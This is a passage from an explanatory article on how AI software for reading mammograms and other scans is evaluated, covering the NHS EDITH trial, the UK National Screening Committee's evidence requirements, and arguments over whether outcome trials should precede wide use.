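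The government announced the NHS trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening in February 2025, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the start of testing. The ethics committee did not approve the study until that November, and the register then gave May 2026 as the planned start. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment had begun. The first main results are unlikely before about 2029.

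#### What the UK screening committee asks for

The UK National Screening Committee commissioned a review in 2021, which found the evidence too weak in quality and quantity to recommend AI for reading mammograms. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) contains the committee's most detailed list of requirements. The committee has since withdrawn the guidance in favour of the review and a position statement, but the guidance explains the reasoning well.

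The committee treated accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. It wanted tests on British screening data with no extra cancer cases added, from women whose images had not been used to train the software. The lower ends of the confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity had to be acceptable, and the software had to be compared with two readers plus arbitration. The committee preferred results at the cut-offs clinics would use over the AUC. It could limit a recommendation to the makes of mammography machine on which a product had worked.

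The committee considered test sets unlikely to be enough for evaluating software that people work with, because readers behave differently in a test. It gave randomised comparisons of the old and new ways of reading as an example of a better design. It made interval cancers a priority because preventing them cannot itself cause overdiagnosis.

If the software found a noticeably different mix of cancers, the committee would accept only interval cancers or longer-term health outcomes as evidence. Ideally, the evidence would come from a trial that randomised women to one way of reading or the other and followed them through treatment. In some cases, the committee would accept linked evidence, which combines accuracy results with evidence from other studies on the benefits of treating the cancers found.

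Under the guidance, routine updates would not need a new application unless they fundamentally changed performance. Once one product had succeeded in a trial, a competing product could sometimes qualify by performing as well on the same British mammograms, provided that the people reading the scans would probably respond to both products in the same way.

### Should outcome trials come before wide use?

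The PLOS analysis proposes that makers prove benefit in stages, as drug companies do. They would run tests on varied archived data before clearance, then a prospective study of at least 500 patients, and after clearance a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, measuring outcomes such as death or quality of life. It argues that few companies will fund such trials unless they have to, because investors reward companies for clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients benefit.

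With only 2,000 women in its AI group, the breast screening trial MASAI would have had about 13 cancers found at screening and three interval cancers in that group, far too few to show any difference. A fixed minimum sample size could therefore lead to many screening trials that are too small to give a clear answer.

The main argument against requiring trials is that they are slow and the software changes in the meantime. The PLOS researchers concede that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and the company has since moved on to version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. MASAI's results probably still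 apply to the newer version, but nobody has tested it in a trial of that size.

Delay can also harm patients. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. If AI can safely halve the number of readings, women who wait longer for results during a trial are worse off.

These objections are weaker than they look, because a trial can test a way of working instead of a single version of the software. EDITH uses several products and includes a separate comparison of their accuracy, and the screening committee's rule on rival products would let later software build on its results. Trials also don't have to be slow when the outcome can be measured early. The chest X-ray trial enrolled its first patients in July 2023 and reported in March 2026, soon enough to spare other British hospitals the cost of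 a prioritisation feature that didn't help.

How much evidence a product needs depends on what it does. Accuracy evidence plus monitoring is usually enough for software that only takes measurements, much as van Leeuwen and colleagues argued. It is also usually enough for fracture software in urgent care, where mistakes are soon discovered and NICE's trial periods work well. The case for relying on accuracy evidence is also fairly strong for TB software in places with no one to read X-rays, as long as a laboratory test confirms the disease before treatment.

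Triage software does little direct harm when it is wrong, but its only purpose is to save time. Buyers should therefore ask for a trial that measures time to treatment. Such a trial can be fairly quick.

The argument for outcome trials is strongest when software reads scans of healthy people or replaces one of the readers. Monitoring takes years to reveal missed cancers, and it can't reveal overdiagnosis without a comparison group. The change may also be hard to reverse, because a programme that stops training people to read mammograms may not have enough readers to go back if the software later proves harmful. The screening committee warned that automation could permanently reduce the health service's capacity to read scans itself, and wanted proof of continuing effectiveness before staff moved to other tasks.
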